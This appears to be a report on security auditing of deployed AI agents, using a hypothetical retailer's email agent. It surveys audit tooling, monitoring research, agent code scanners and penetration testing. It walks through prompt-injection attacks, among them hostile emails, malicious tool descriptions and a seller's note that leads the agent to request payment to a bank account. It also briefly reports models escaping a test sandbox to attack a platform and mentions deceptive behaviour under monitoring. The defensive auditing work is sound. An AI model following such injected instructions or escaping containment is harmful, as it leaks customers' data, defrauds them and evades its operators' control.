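# Auditing deployed AI systems for security, and the tools still missing

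## What a security audit of a deployed AI system is, and the evidence that tools are missing

In a security audit of a deployed AI system, an auditor uses evidence and stated criteria to judge whether the system is secure in practice, with real users, live data and connections to other software. A company may want an audit before it gives a chatbot access to customer records, a buyer before signing a contract, and a regulator after something has gone wrong. The form comes from financial auditing and security reviews of ordinary software, but the practice is young, and "audit" can mean very different amounts of work. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a field scan of the people and organisations that audit algorithms, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) found that AI audits "remain poorly defined" and warned that this makes it hard to verify a claim that a product has been audited.

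### The parts of a deployed system

A retailer might use an AI customer-service agent to answer its support email. When a customer writes to ask where a parcel is, ordinary software puts the retailer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the text of the email and passes both to a model. The model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input into an output. Its first output is a request to look up the customer in the database. The software runs that query and returns the record to the model. The model then outputs a reply, which the software sends to the customer.

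An AI system is a model together with the prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and ordinary software around it. The difference between model and system matters to an auditor because the developer may have tested the model thoroughly, while a retailer deploying it let the database tool read every customer's record. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as querying a database or sending email, over several steps. A chatbot that can only talk is an AI system but not an agent, and the worst it can do on its own is produce bad text.

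A system counts as deployed once it is in at least partial working use outside a test environment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same threshold. NIST published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. A retailer's pilot that answers email from fifty real customers is deployed, even if the retailer calls it an experiment.

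An evaluation measures what a model or system does under set conditions. For example, the retailer sends the agent 500 prepared emails, each containing a hidden hostile instruction, and counts how often the agent obeys. Red-teaming means testing the system by attacking it as an adversary would. A red-teamer goes beyond the prepared emails, rewriting an email after each refusal until something works or time runs out. Monitoring means continuing to measure the system while it is in use, for instance by counting each day how many customer records the agent opens per email.

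An audit can draw on all of these, and it adds a set of criteria and a conclusion. People in the field find the difference between monitoring and an audit confusing. A participant in one of NIST's workshops asked about it, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two among their open questions. As defined here, monitoring produces a stream of measurements with no natural end. An audit uses such measurements as part of the evidence for a judgement about a particular system on a particular date, which may include whether the monitoring works.

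### From scope to opinion

The auditor and the retailer start by writing down the scope of the audit, including which system and version it covers, over which period and against which attackers. If the scope includes the agent but not the mail filter in front of it or the company that hosts the model, a clean result is no evidence that either is secure, and a reader who sees only the certificate won't know they were left out.

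The auditor next needs criteria specific enough to test, such as "No text in an incoming email can cause the agent to read the record of any customer other than the sender" rather than "The agent is secure." These criteria can come from a contract, a published standard, a law or the retailer's own policy. Audits of conventional software follow the same sequence, but more of their criteria usually come from a specification of what the program should do.

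The auditor then collects evidence, such as configuration files, access rights, logs, test results and interviews with the staff who run the system. A finding is the result of comparing a piece of evidence with a criterion. Suppose the criterion allows the agent to read only the sender's rows in the database, but the agent logs in with an account that can read every row. In the finding, the auditor records that mismatch, its cause (perhaps an engineer reused an old account) and what an attacker could do with it.

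The audit ends with an opinion, an overall conclusion that the system meets the criteria, fails them, or meets them with named exceptions. A good opinion also states an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the conclusion deserves. An auditor who spent two days reading documents and one who spent six weeks attacking the live system may both write "no serious flaws found", but the second auditor's finding deserves more confidence. If the evidence is too thin to support any opinion, the auditor should decline to give one.

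### Security, safety and fairness

A security question involves an adversary who wants an outcome the owner has not allowed. It also involves an asset worth protecting, such as customer records, and a permission that defines who may do what with that asset. Safety is broader because it also covers harm that nobody intended, as when the agent gives a customer dangerous advice about a battery. Fairness concerns differences in how groups of people are treated, as when the agent grants refunds more readily to customers who write polished English.

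Some writers define security much more broadly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by authors from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and five other organisations, includes the use of AI to strengthen ordinary cyber defences and the question of whether a model makes cyberattacks on other people more likely. Both matter, but an audit of the retailer's agent can mostly set them aside and test whether this system withstands attack and stays within its permissions.

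The categories overlap. If the agent occasionally mixes up two customers named Smith and mails one the other's address, that is a mistake and a privacy problem. If an outsider learns how to provoke the mix-up on purpose, the same defect is also a security hole. The adversary can also be the agent itself. One of the four themes that Gekker and colleagues cover is agents, including the case in which an agent acts against the infrastructure it runs on. An auditor can use much the same tools for that case, since a limit on database access holds whether the attempt to exceed it comes from a criminal or from the model's own misdirected behaviour.

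Defences can also be unfair to some users. A filter that discards suspicious email may discard more legitimate mail from people who write in a second language. Testing in only one language is at least as serious a problem for security. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 conference talk on audit tools, included the criticism that evaluation tools often rely on single-language methods that ignore context. If the retailer's customers write in six languages and the test attacks are all in English, the auditor learns little about how the system handles attacks in the other five.

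### The main kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text placed in a system's input or data that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Here it could be a line in an email telling the agent to fetch another customer's record. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or looks things up in. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the subject line. Theft covers both the private data the system can reach and the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and which a thief could run elsewhere without the original safeguards. Abuse of tools and permissions means getting the agent to use its legitimate access, such as its right to send email, for a purpose its owner never approved.

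These usually happen as parts of a single attack. In the mailbox case, the attacker's email is the injection, the database query is the abuse of a tool, and the reply containing the record is the theft. The whole attack may take a few seconds. It works because the agent reads text from strangers, can reach private records and can send messages out. Removing any one of those abilities would stop this theft, but the retailer bought the agent because it combines all three.

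Whether an audit should cover weight theft depends on how the retailer deploys the model. If the retailer rents the model from a provider and sends it text over the internet, the weights are on the provider's machines, and the retailer's auditor will probably never have access to them. A retailer that runs an openly published model on its own servers has no secret weights to lose, unless it has trained the model further on its customers' correspondence. In that case the weights may contain traces of private data and belong in the audit.

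For the retailer's agent, an auditor would have to establish at least the following:

- which model, in which version, and which surrounding components are running today, and whether they match what the retailer believes it installed;
- what the agent's database account allows, as distinct from what the system prompt tells the agent to do;
- whether text in an email or an attachment can make the agent open the wrong record, or send a record to the wrong person;
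- how often such an attack succeeds, over how many attempts, and what that rate implies for a mailbox that takes in thousands of emails a day;
- whether the logs tie each reply to the email, the query and the model version behind it, and whether an intruder could alter them;
- whether anybody would notice an attack under way, and how quickly the retailer could repair the flaw and check the repair;
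- whether the model carries a backdoor or some other hidden behaviour that ordinary replies would not reveal;
- what access the auditor had, and who paid for the audit.

A system prompt may include an instruction such as "only look up the person who wrote to you", but a cleverly written email may override it. If the restriction is instead set in the database account, ordinary software enforces it whatever the model outputs. An auditor who finds only the instruction and reports it as a database restriction has made a serious error.

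### Many checklists, little access

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines how much auditors can do with existing tools, looking at AI auditing in general. It counts as a tool anything that helps an auditor, from software to a printed framework. A search of academic studies, news articles, government reports and similar material in August 2022 found 148 tools. Further searches added 181 by October 2022 and another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390. A February 2025 version of the study raises the total to 435. The study also draws on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, government agencies, newsrooms and civil society groups.

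The study sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. The counts below cover 390 tools but add up to 412, so some tools evidently appear at more than one stage. The right-hand column applies each stage to the retailer's agent and is not part of the study.

| Stage of the audit | Tools | Use in auditing the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Learning what has gone wrong with similar agents |
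| Standards identification and management | 184 | Choosing criteria |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Getting controlled access to the model or its data |
| Data collection | 42 | Gathering an independent record of what the agent does |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Running tests and computing results |
| Audit communication | 2 | Presenting the findings |
| Advocacy | 13 | Pressing the retailer to act on them |

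Standards and performance analysis account for 300 of these entries, while harms discovery, communication and advocacy together account for 58. The large number of standards tools makes the field look better equipped than it is, because 75 of the 184 are statements of principle, another 41 are checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8% include any code or data. An auditor of the email agent could collect many documents saying that the agent should be secure and still have no criterion precise enough to test.

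Many of the practitioners wanted standard frameworks, but they found the existing ones too vague about procedure and too narrow in subject, with most of the attention on fairness. One interviewee from civil society, uneasy that legislators were already writing the word "audit" into policy, asked, "What are we auditing for?" An earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, found that 62% used existing tools of some sort, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the audit as a whole.

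Fewer of the tools are for security than the table suggests. Security has no stage or category of its own in this classification. Adversarial testing appears as one item under accuracy evaluation, next to benchmarks and A/B tests. Within performance analysis, the study counts 63 tools for accuracy and safety, 33 for explaining a model's outputs and 27 for fairness. Not all of the 116 tools would help an auditor attack an email agent, and the study gives no figure for how many would.

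Practitioners also doubted some of the tools they had. The most popular performance-analysis tool on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues cite research that finds such estimates easy to misuse, but note that official guidance often suggests explainability tools of this type. About 30% of the performance-analysis tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how they work.

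Access was one of the problems interviewees raised most often. Only 12 tools gave auditors controlled access to a model or its data, and for-profit companies had built three quarters of them. Operators often didn't disclose details like how they had sampled the data or which version of the model was running. Auditors frequently had to declare in advance what they planned to study before they could use an operator's access programme. This can undermine a security audit, because an operator that knows which attacks are coming can block those and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

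Auditors who gather evidence on their own write custom programs to collect data from live services, and these programs break constantly. In the United States, auditors who break a platform's terms of service could also face criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane". Once auditors have the data, they must make sense of it. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the job was working out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and finding meaningful measures in them. The survey found no tool built for managing or cleaning audit data, and no public registry of audit reports, so whoever audits the next retailer's email agent will probably have no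 earlier reports to consult.

How far do these results carry over to security? Partly, I would not say fully.

Ojewale and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional networks and by referral. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were with people in North America and the rest were with people in Europe. The study covered accountability in general and paid no special attention to attackers. The search for the 390 tools was conducted in English and ended in September 2023, before agents with access to mailboxes and databases were common products. Security auditors would have just as much trouble with access, unclear criteria and messy data, but the proportions in the table are a less reliable guide to the security tools available now.

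### Monitoring products without agreed methods

Rao and colleagues come closer to the systems at issue here because they focus on deployed generative AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit behind the report, held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one each for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. Staff also reviewed papers on monitoring, starting with 23 and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers under the same themes.

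The result is a scheme of six monitoring categories and a long list of challenges, some common to all six and others specific to one. The middle column below again applies the scheme to the retailer.

| Category | What the retailer would watch | Challenges specific to the category |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about parcels are still correct | 5 |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up and responds in time | 2 |
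| Human factors | How customers understand and react to the replies | 6 |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the agent | 1 |
| Compliance | Whether the agent keeps to laws and policies | 2 |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people beyond the single exchange | 3 |

The only challenge the report lists under security is detecting deceptive behaviour, meaning a model that acts differently when somebody is watching it. Prompt injection, poisoned data and the abuse of tools have no entries of their own, so the report does not provide a list of missing defences against attack. The single entry mostly reflects how the report categorises challenges, not a belief among the experts that these problems are solved. Many security problems, such as the reporting of incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities, appear among the cross-cutting challenges instead. Security also took up a larger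 share of the literature than of the workshop discussion.

The cross-cutting part is more useful to an auditor, above all the gap that Rao and colleagues describe as a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said they had no standards to monitor against and often could not tell what to measure. Some did not know what anyone was supposed to do after a monitor flagged an anomaly. One asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anybody had assessed them. Such tools do exist, and Rao and colleagues describe a quickly expanding market with both proprietary and open-source products. The retailer can therefore buy a monitor for its agent, but it will struggle to find independent evidence that the monitor catches attacks.

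Several barriers help explain why standards are slow to come. Measures that suit one use may be worthless in another, and participants complained that this stops them from building common monitoring platforms. An agent may also give different results when given the same task twice, which makes it harder to tell a fault from ordinary variation. Close monitoring also creates a privacy risk. To monitor the email agent closely, the retailer has to keep copies of what customers wrote and what the database returned, and those copies are valuable to attackers.

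Where to report findings is also unsettled. One participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and added that it was still unclear. If an auditor gets the email agent to leak a record, the retailer, the company that supplied the agent software or the model's developer might be responsible for the flaw, and each may reasonably say that another is.

The NIST report can establish that practitioners lack methods they trust, but not how badly any particular product performs. It summarizes what informed people were worried about in the spring of 2025, using notes and chat logs because nobody recorded the sessions. Nobody tested a monitoring tool for the report.

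### How specialists rank the problem

*AI Security Priorities* focuses on security and relies on expert judgment to set priorities. Gekker and colleagues first interviewed senior people in AI governance, cybersecurity and AI development. They then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored the candidate priorities. Seven other experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. The importance score is the average of the experts' ratings. A second score, for cost-effectiveness, weighs importance against the effort required and the amount of work already under way.

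The experts ranked "Develop assessment and auditing protocols for AI companies and systems" seventh in importance. This task involves developing protocols and tools to audit and verify security systematically. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets ranked first, and permission frameworks for agents, which bear on what the retailer's agent may read and send, ranked third. Auditing protocols did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second and security standards seventh. The experts may have considered auditing important but difficult, and seen better value in some of the pieces an audit needs.

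The exact rank is not very reliable. With 14 people scoring, one or two different participants might have moved an item by several places. The paper also discloses a commercial interest at length. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessment and auditing to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them hold equity in it. The company could profit if others adopt the recommendation on auditing protocols. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, so the company's involvement began before the writing. However, RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure first and then check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the interested parties.

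The recommendation may still be right, because people who audit AI systems for a living are likely to know where their tools fail. But they also gain when others believe those tools are inadequate. The agenda does cite one piece of evidence from outside the group. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* for 2025 found that 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, while 37% reported having a process to evaluate the security of AI tools before deploying them. The 37% counts organisations with any such process, which could range from a month of attack testing to a signed form.

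## How auditing AI differs from auditing conventional software

An organisation that checks its AI tools will probably start with the methods it already uses on other software, because its staff know them, its contracts mention them, and they work well on ordinary programs. But each method depends on an assumption about how programs behave, which usually holds for the ordinary software inside an AI system but often doesn't hold for the model. The table applies five standard methods to the retailer's email agent.

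| Method | What the auditor does | What has to be true | Is it true of the email agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against a specification | Compares behaviour with a written account of correct behaviour | Somebody can write that account | For database access, but not for replies |
| Static code analysis | Searches the source code for dangerous patterns without running it | The code determines the behaviour | Inside each tool, but not for the model's choice of tool |
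| Fuzzing and test coverage | Feeds in masses of odd inputs and measures how much code they reach | Failures are obvious, and reaching the code means testing the behaviour | For the attachment reader, but not for the model |
| Penetration testing | Attacks the running system as an intruder would | Each flaw has a cause that the owner can find and remove | For ordinary flaws, but only partly for prompt injection |
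| Version and configuration control | Checks which code and settings are running and who approved them | The same code and settings give the same behaviour | Roughly, if the records also cover the model, prompts, documents and tools |

### Checking behaviour against a specification

The specification for a program that calculates sales tax gives the rate for each type of goods, so an auditor can work out the correct tax on any purchase and compare it with the program's output. If the two differ, the program has a defect.

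Nobody can write such a specification for the email agent's replies. Customers may write anything, most emails have many acceptable answers, and there is no complete list of the unacceptable ones. The model's developer trained it on examples, and the retailer added a system prompt that might cover a few dozen situations. The nearest substitute is a set of test emails with agreed criteria for the answers. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, calls this model performance validation and includes it mainly as a way to detect that somebody has poisoned the model. The test set covers only the situations its writers thought of, and attackers look for situations it doesn't cover.

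The retailer can narrow the problem by specifying the conditions under which the agent should work. In *We need a new way to measure AI security*, the security company Trail of Bits proposed borrowing the concept of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it describes the conditions a vehicle can handle. The email agent's domain might be messages about existing orders, in six languages, without attachments. Ordinary software can pass some messages outside that domain to a human, though deciding whether a message is about an order may take another model.

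An agent's actions are much easier to specify than its words. "The agent opens only the sender's record" and "no refund above £50 without approval" are rules that a program can check from the tool call itself. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) calls these structural policies. It contrasts them with rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, and leaves open how a machine could decide whether an agent has followed rules of that second kind. An auditor can therefore still check the email agent against a specification, provided that the specification covers the agent's actions and isn't meant to cover everything it writes.

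### Reading the code

Static analysis finds flaws in source code without running the program. A common form, taint analysis, traces untrusted data through the code. For example, if an online shop inserts search text directly into an SQL database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a product name, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection. A taint analyser marks the search box as a source of untrusted data and the database call as a dangerous destination, then reports any path between them that doesn't clean the data.

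A static analyser can trace the path data takes through conventional software because a programmer wrote every step of it. In an agent, the source code lists the available tools, but the model's output determines which tool runs next and with what input. A developer who built an analyser for prompt injection wrote on DZone, a programming site, that "there's no static data flow in LLM agent code". This slightly overstates the problem, since the code inside each tool still has an ordinary data flow. But an analyser can't determine from the source whether a stranger's email will lead the model to call the tool that sends messages.

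An auditor can't learn how a model will behave by reading its weights, because they contain no line such as "ignore instructions found in emails". Researchers have methods for inspecting weights and internal computations, but these require special access and produce much less definite results than reading source code.

### A scanner built for agent code

Some newer analysers focus on the software around the model. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source one for agents written in Python. The paper's opening example contains three flaws: a calculator tool runs any expression it receives as code, a function pastes a user's text into the system prompt, and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) configuration file lets an untrusted outside server write anywhere on the disk. MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Two widely used general scanners, Bandit and Semgrep,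 typically report only the calculator flaw.

Agent Audit runs four scanners in parallel, which check Python code, passwords and keys, MCP configuration files, and excessive privileges. Its 57 rules cover all ten categories in OWASP's list of risks for agents. The supply chain category, which covers outside software and tools, has the most rules, with ten. The taint analysis treats the output of a model call as untrusted, just as a conventional analyser treats input from a web form.

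The auditing tool gives each finding a confidence score. A finding starts at 0.90 in a function that the code marks as a tool, because the model may supply the function's input, and at 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the code appears to clean the input, the auditing tool multiplies the score by 0.20. It suppresses findings below 0.30, so a finding that started at 0.90 drops to 0.18 and is suppressed. A check on the input's data type counts as cleaning. This could hide real flaws, because the check can confirm that the input is text but doesn't make hostile text safe.

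Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known flaws to test the tool. Agent Audit found 40 of them, a recall of 95.2%, and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found ten, or 23.8%. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) break recall down by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Number of flaws | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
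| Injection and running hostile code | 19 | 100% | 47.4% | 57.9% |
| MCP configuration and components | 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Data and authentication | 14 | 85.7% | 7.1% | 0% |

Bandit's overall figure of 29.7% needs a correction. It is based on 11 flaws found and 26 missed, a total of 37. Agent Audit's *agent-audit* page on GitHub gives the same percentage for an earlier benchmark of 19 samples, so the figure seems to come from that benchmark. With a total of 42, it would be 26.2%, which changes little in the comparison.

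Zhang and colleagues attribute the zeros on MCP configuration to the way general scanners treat configuration files, as data with no meaning for security, and write that this kind of analysis is "fundamentally beyond the reach" of both rival tools. Yet in their own feature comparison, they list Semgrep as partially supporting MCP file analysis. A zero may therefore mean only that nobody had written the rules, which an auditor could do in a few days. The result does show that a retailer who runs a general scanner with its usual settings should expect no warning about an MCP server with too much access.

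The same team wrote Agent Audit's rules and built its benchmark, so they knew which flaws they were looking for. An independent team with its own samples would probably measure a lower recall. The tool follows data only within a single function. If one function reads an email and passes the text to a second function that runs it, Agent Audit doesn't trace the connection.

### The 617 findings

Nian and colleagues argue that agents in general lack basic security, citing an archived scan the scanner made of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan lists 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 of them as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concern tool misuse, in which a tool accepts input from the model without checking it.

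Nian and colleagues don't say how many of the 617 findings are real flaws, and there are reasons to expect many false positives. The scan used version 0.15.1 of Agent Audit, and version 0.16 produces 79% fewer false positives, according to the tool's GitHub page. The project site lists 49 rules for version 0.16.0, so the findings did not come from the 57-rule set in the paper. Three of the scanned projects, OpenHands, SWE-agent and CodeAct, are agents whose job includes running code, so a rule against running code from a model will naturally flag them. Generative Agents is a research simulation and MLAgentBench is a benchmark, so neither is good evidence about commercial systems that answer customers.

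In a later scan, Nian and colleagues ran version 0.18.2 of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and got 680 findings. The tool's automatic sorting classed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions wide privileges on purpose. Of the remaining 65, they list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The earlier count of 617 shouldn't be read as a number of vulnerabilities either, though the same 90% reduction can't be applied to it because both the version and the target differ.

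Other scanners for agents have the same problem. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) audits the source code of software that runs agents on a user's own machine. In a preliminary test of its rules on live code, a person had to sort the real flaws from the other findings. Scanners for conventional software have this problem too. *How to Find Vulnerabilities in Source Code*, by the team behind OpenHands, one of the six scanned projects, warns that many scanner findings are on code paths an attacker can never reach.

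Even with perfect triage, the auditor would not know what the agent does. Suppose Agent Audit flags the email agent's lookup tool because the tool pastes the model's output into a database command. The auditor then knows that a hostile string would do damage if it reached the tool, but not whether an email can get the model to produce that string, or how often. Zhang and colleagues, who built Agent Audit, say it runs no prompt-injection attacks.

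A scan can also find nothing wrong with a system that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the retailer's lookup tool correctly takes a customer number and returns that customer's record. An attacker's email then causes the model to supply somebody else's number. The request is well formed and comes from an account with permission to make it, so the database returns the record, and the model includes it in its reply. The scanner has nothing to flag in the tool's code, because the error lies in who asked for the record and why. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes how pattern-based scanners also missed logic and authorisation flaws in ordinary applications, although the comparison comes from a company that sells a competing kind of scanner.

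Each static tool for agents checks a narrow property. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reviews several of them and finds that none specifically checks whether an agent can get stuck in a loop that keeps triggering costly actions. This might happen to the retailer if its refund tool paid out but returned an unclear error message, and the model kept trying again, issuing another refund each time. Agent Audit flags some agents that lack a limit on repetitions, but checking that a limit would stop this particular loop is harder than checking that one exists.

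MCP servers add another blind spot, because each one describes its tools in plain language that the model reads, and a malicious description can carry instructions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) points out that conventional static analysers don't model these descriptions. The paper's own tool combines static rules with optional runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment). These runs give the auditor some evidence of what the server does, in addition to what its code contains.

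### Fuzzing, coverage and varying outputs

A fuzzer generates many strange inputs, often by mutating valid ones, and feeds them to a program until something breaks. It can run unattended for weeks because a crash is easy to recognise. Test coverage complements fuzzing by measuring what share of the code the inputs have reached, which reveals any parts they have missed.

Both still work on the email agent's attachment reader, which is ordinary software that turns a PDF into text, but they work badly on the model. When the agent leaks a record, it sends a polite, grammatical email instead of crashing, and only somebody who knows whose record it is can see that anything went wrong. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends pairing each attack with its own means of detection. For example, the auditor could put a fake customer with a unique phone number in the database and search every reply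 for that number. Some harmful outputs have no such pattern, so a person or another model has to judge them, which is slower and introduces its own errors.

Code coverage is even less useful for auditing AI models. A model performs much the same calculation on every email, whether it contains an attack or a question about a parcel, so a single message can reach nearly all of the code that runs the model. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing about the behaviour tested from a figure of 98% code coverage. The OWASP AI Exchange instead asks testers to state which layers of the system they attacked, how deeply and with how many inputs, and to report untested categories of threat as findings. This is sensible, but an auditor who reports trying 3,000 emails in six languages still can't say what share of all possible attacks that represents.

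Conventional testing assumes that repeating a test gives the same result. A model's raw output is a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software often picks among the likely tokens at random. The same email can therefore produce a refusal one day and a leak the next, even if nothing has changed. A test of ten independent runs will miss an attack that works once in fifty attempts about 82% of the time, and deciding how many runs are enough is a statistical question. The order of messages also matters. A model that resists a hostile request in one email may comply when the attacker spreads it over ten, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns that success in single-message tests does not predict the result of a long exchange.

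Some of the older technique of watching a program run applies quite directly to AI systems. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and Singer, 2026) runs MCP tools under controlled conditions and checks whether data from files, settings or the tool's input appears in text the model will see. If a parcel-tracking tool copies a private file into its answer, the auditor has direct evidence of a leak. The method's strength is that it doesn't depend on predicting how the model will react to that text, but this also means it doesn't test the reaction.

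### Penetration testing and the single channel

A penetration tester attacks a running system with the owner's permission and reports every way in they find. Penetration testing transfers to AI systems better than the other methods because the tester needs a goal and some access, but not a specification or readable code. The tester can attack the retailer's mail server, login pages and tool servers in the usual way, and can also write hostile emails. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining the two kinds of attack, since an MCP server may be open to SQL injection like any other server.

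The difficulty with AI systems starts when the owner tries to fix what the tester found. In conventional software, a programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Once the programmer has done this properly, the auditor can test the repair and close the finding.

Nobody has an equivalent repair for prompt injection. The system prompt, the customer's email and the database record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in emails, or filter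 its input. According to The Record, the NCSC objects that all such approaches try to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* concludes that prompt injection is a residual risk, which an organisation has to manage because no product will remove it. An attacker may be able to coerce the model into using its tools, so a designer should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them.

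How much a retest can prove depends on the fix. Suppose a tester's email to a retailer's AI system extracts another customer's record, and the retailer responds by blocking that wording. A passing retest shows only that this wording no longer works, or that it failed on the attempts made. A patient attacker will try other wordings. If the retailer instead restricts the system's database account, the auditor can test the restriction without involving the model. The OWASP AI Exchange advises sending crafted tool calls straight to the layer that checks permissions. For example, the auditor can request customer 4412's record while the system is handling an email from customer 87, and the software will either refuse the request or return the record.

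For attacks that depend on the model, the tester should report the steps to reproduce each one and how often it worked, such as "succeeded in 7 of 200 attempts." A plain "fixed" would often be false, though readers used to conventional reports may find a success rate unsatisfying.

### Version and configuration control

With conventional software, an auditor checks which version is running, compares the settings with an approved list and looks at who authorised each change. If nothing has changed since the last audit, most of that audit's conclusions still hold. New attacks may appear and the outside world may change, but the program itself will behave as it did before.

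The email agent can change without any change to the retailer's application code. The provider may replace the model behind the same service name. A marketing employee may edit the system prompt to make the replies friendlier. Somebody may upload a new returns policy to the folder the agent searches, or the company that runs the parcel-tracking tool may rewrite its description. Any of these changes can create a vulnerability that wasn't there during the audit, and none of them will appear in a change log that covers only application code.

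Most of the remedy is conventional. The retailer can keep prompts, documents and tool descriptions under the same version control as its code, with the same approvals. Agent Audit has a rule that compares the tools an MCP server offers with a saved baseline and reports differences. Deletions need checking too, because the agent may still find an old copy of a withdrawn document in its search index or in a cache. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing for this.

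The auditor should also attack the configuration that customers use. Testing the bare model, without the mail filter and with a different prompt, tests a different system. If the model is rented, the retailer may be unable to confirm which version is running. An audit therefore has to establish what is running before it tests anything, and a list of components alone may not be enough to do that.

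### The case that this is mostly ordinary security

Some experienced security people think the AI field exaggerates these differences. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reported on a workshop where several of them spoke. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, argued that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Jonathan Spring, of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted organisations to manage AI flaws through the processes they already have for software. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that secure development practices would have removed "about half" of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

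Ellis has a commercial interest, since Bugcrowd sells programmes that pay outsiders to find software flaws. Government agencies without such an interest have given related advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, strongly recommends that organisations align the risks of agents with their existing security arrangements.

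There is good evidence that ordinary flaws do serious damage in agents. In one of the best-known cases, an arithmetic component in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, executed text from the model as program code. Zhang and colleagues include a reproduction of this flaw in their benchmark. Grith's *We Audited the Security of 7 Open-Source AI Agents* gives several more examples from OpenClaw. OpenClaw trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same machine, and some common server set-ups made every outside connection look local, so strangers could get in without a password. Grith also cites a scan that found about 1,000 installations open to anyone. Grith's report is a vendor's blog post and deserves some caution, but the flaw would be familiar to anyone who has audited a web server.

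In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Aleksandra Sowa, in Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), puts much of the blame on defects that had accumulated in conventional software for decades and that the models could find. She also argues that auditing AI is newly difficult because often even the best scientists don't understand what goes on inside a model.

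None of this gives a reliable proportion. McIlvenny's estimate of half is one specialist's, based on the cases she had seen, and it doesn't account for the other half. The public record probably over-represents ordinary flaws too, because software vulnerability databases have been developed over decades to describe problems like a missing password check and are poorly suited to recording a prompt injection that works one time in thirty.

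The retailer's agent is a fairer test. Suppose an auditor reviews it thoroughly by conventional methods and finds that the attachment reader relies on an outdated library, the database password sits in a configuration file, the database account can read every customer's row, and the email tool will send to any address. These are all ordinary flaws with standard fixes. Once they are fixed, the theft described at the start of this report fails. A hostile email may still steer the model, but the database rejects the request for another customer's record, and the email tool blocks messages to unknown addresses. On this evidence, the security traditionalists are largely right, because conventional work has prevented the worst outcome without making the model any harder to fool.

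Suppose the retailer lets outside sellers attach delivery notes to orders. A dishonest seller writes a note telling the agent to say that customs charges must be paid into a certain bank account. When the customer asks where the parcel is, the agent opens the correct record, reads the note and sends that customer a convincing request for money. Every permission check passes because the agent has done only what it is allowed to do. The retailer could block links to unknown websites or ban bank details in replies, and should probably do both, but the seller could then try a phone number. To learn how often the trick works, the auditor has to run many such notes through the model and read the replies.

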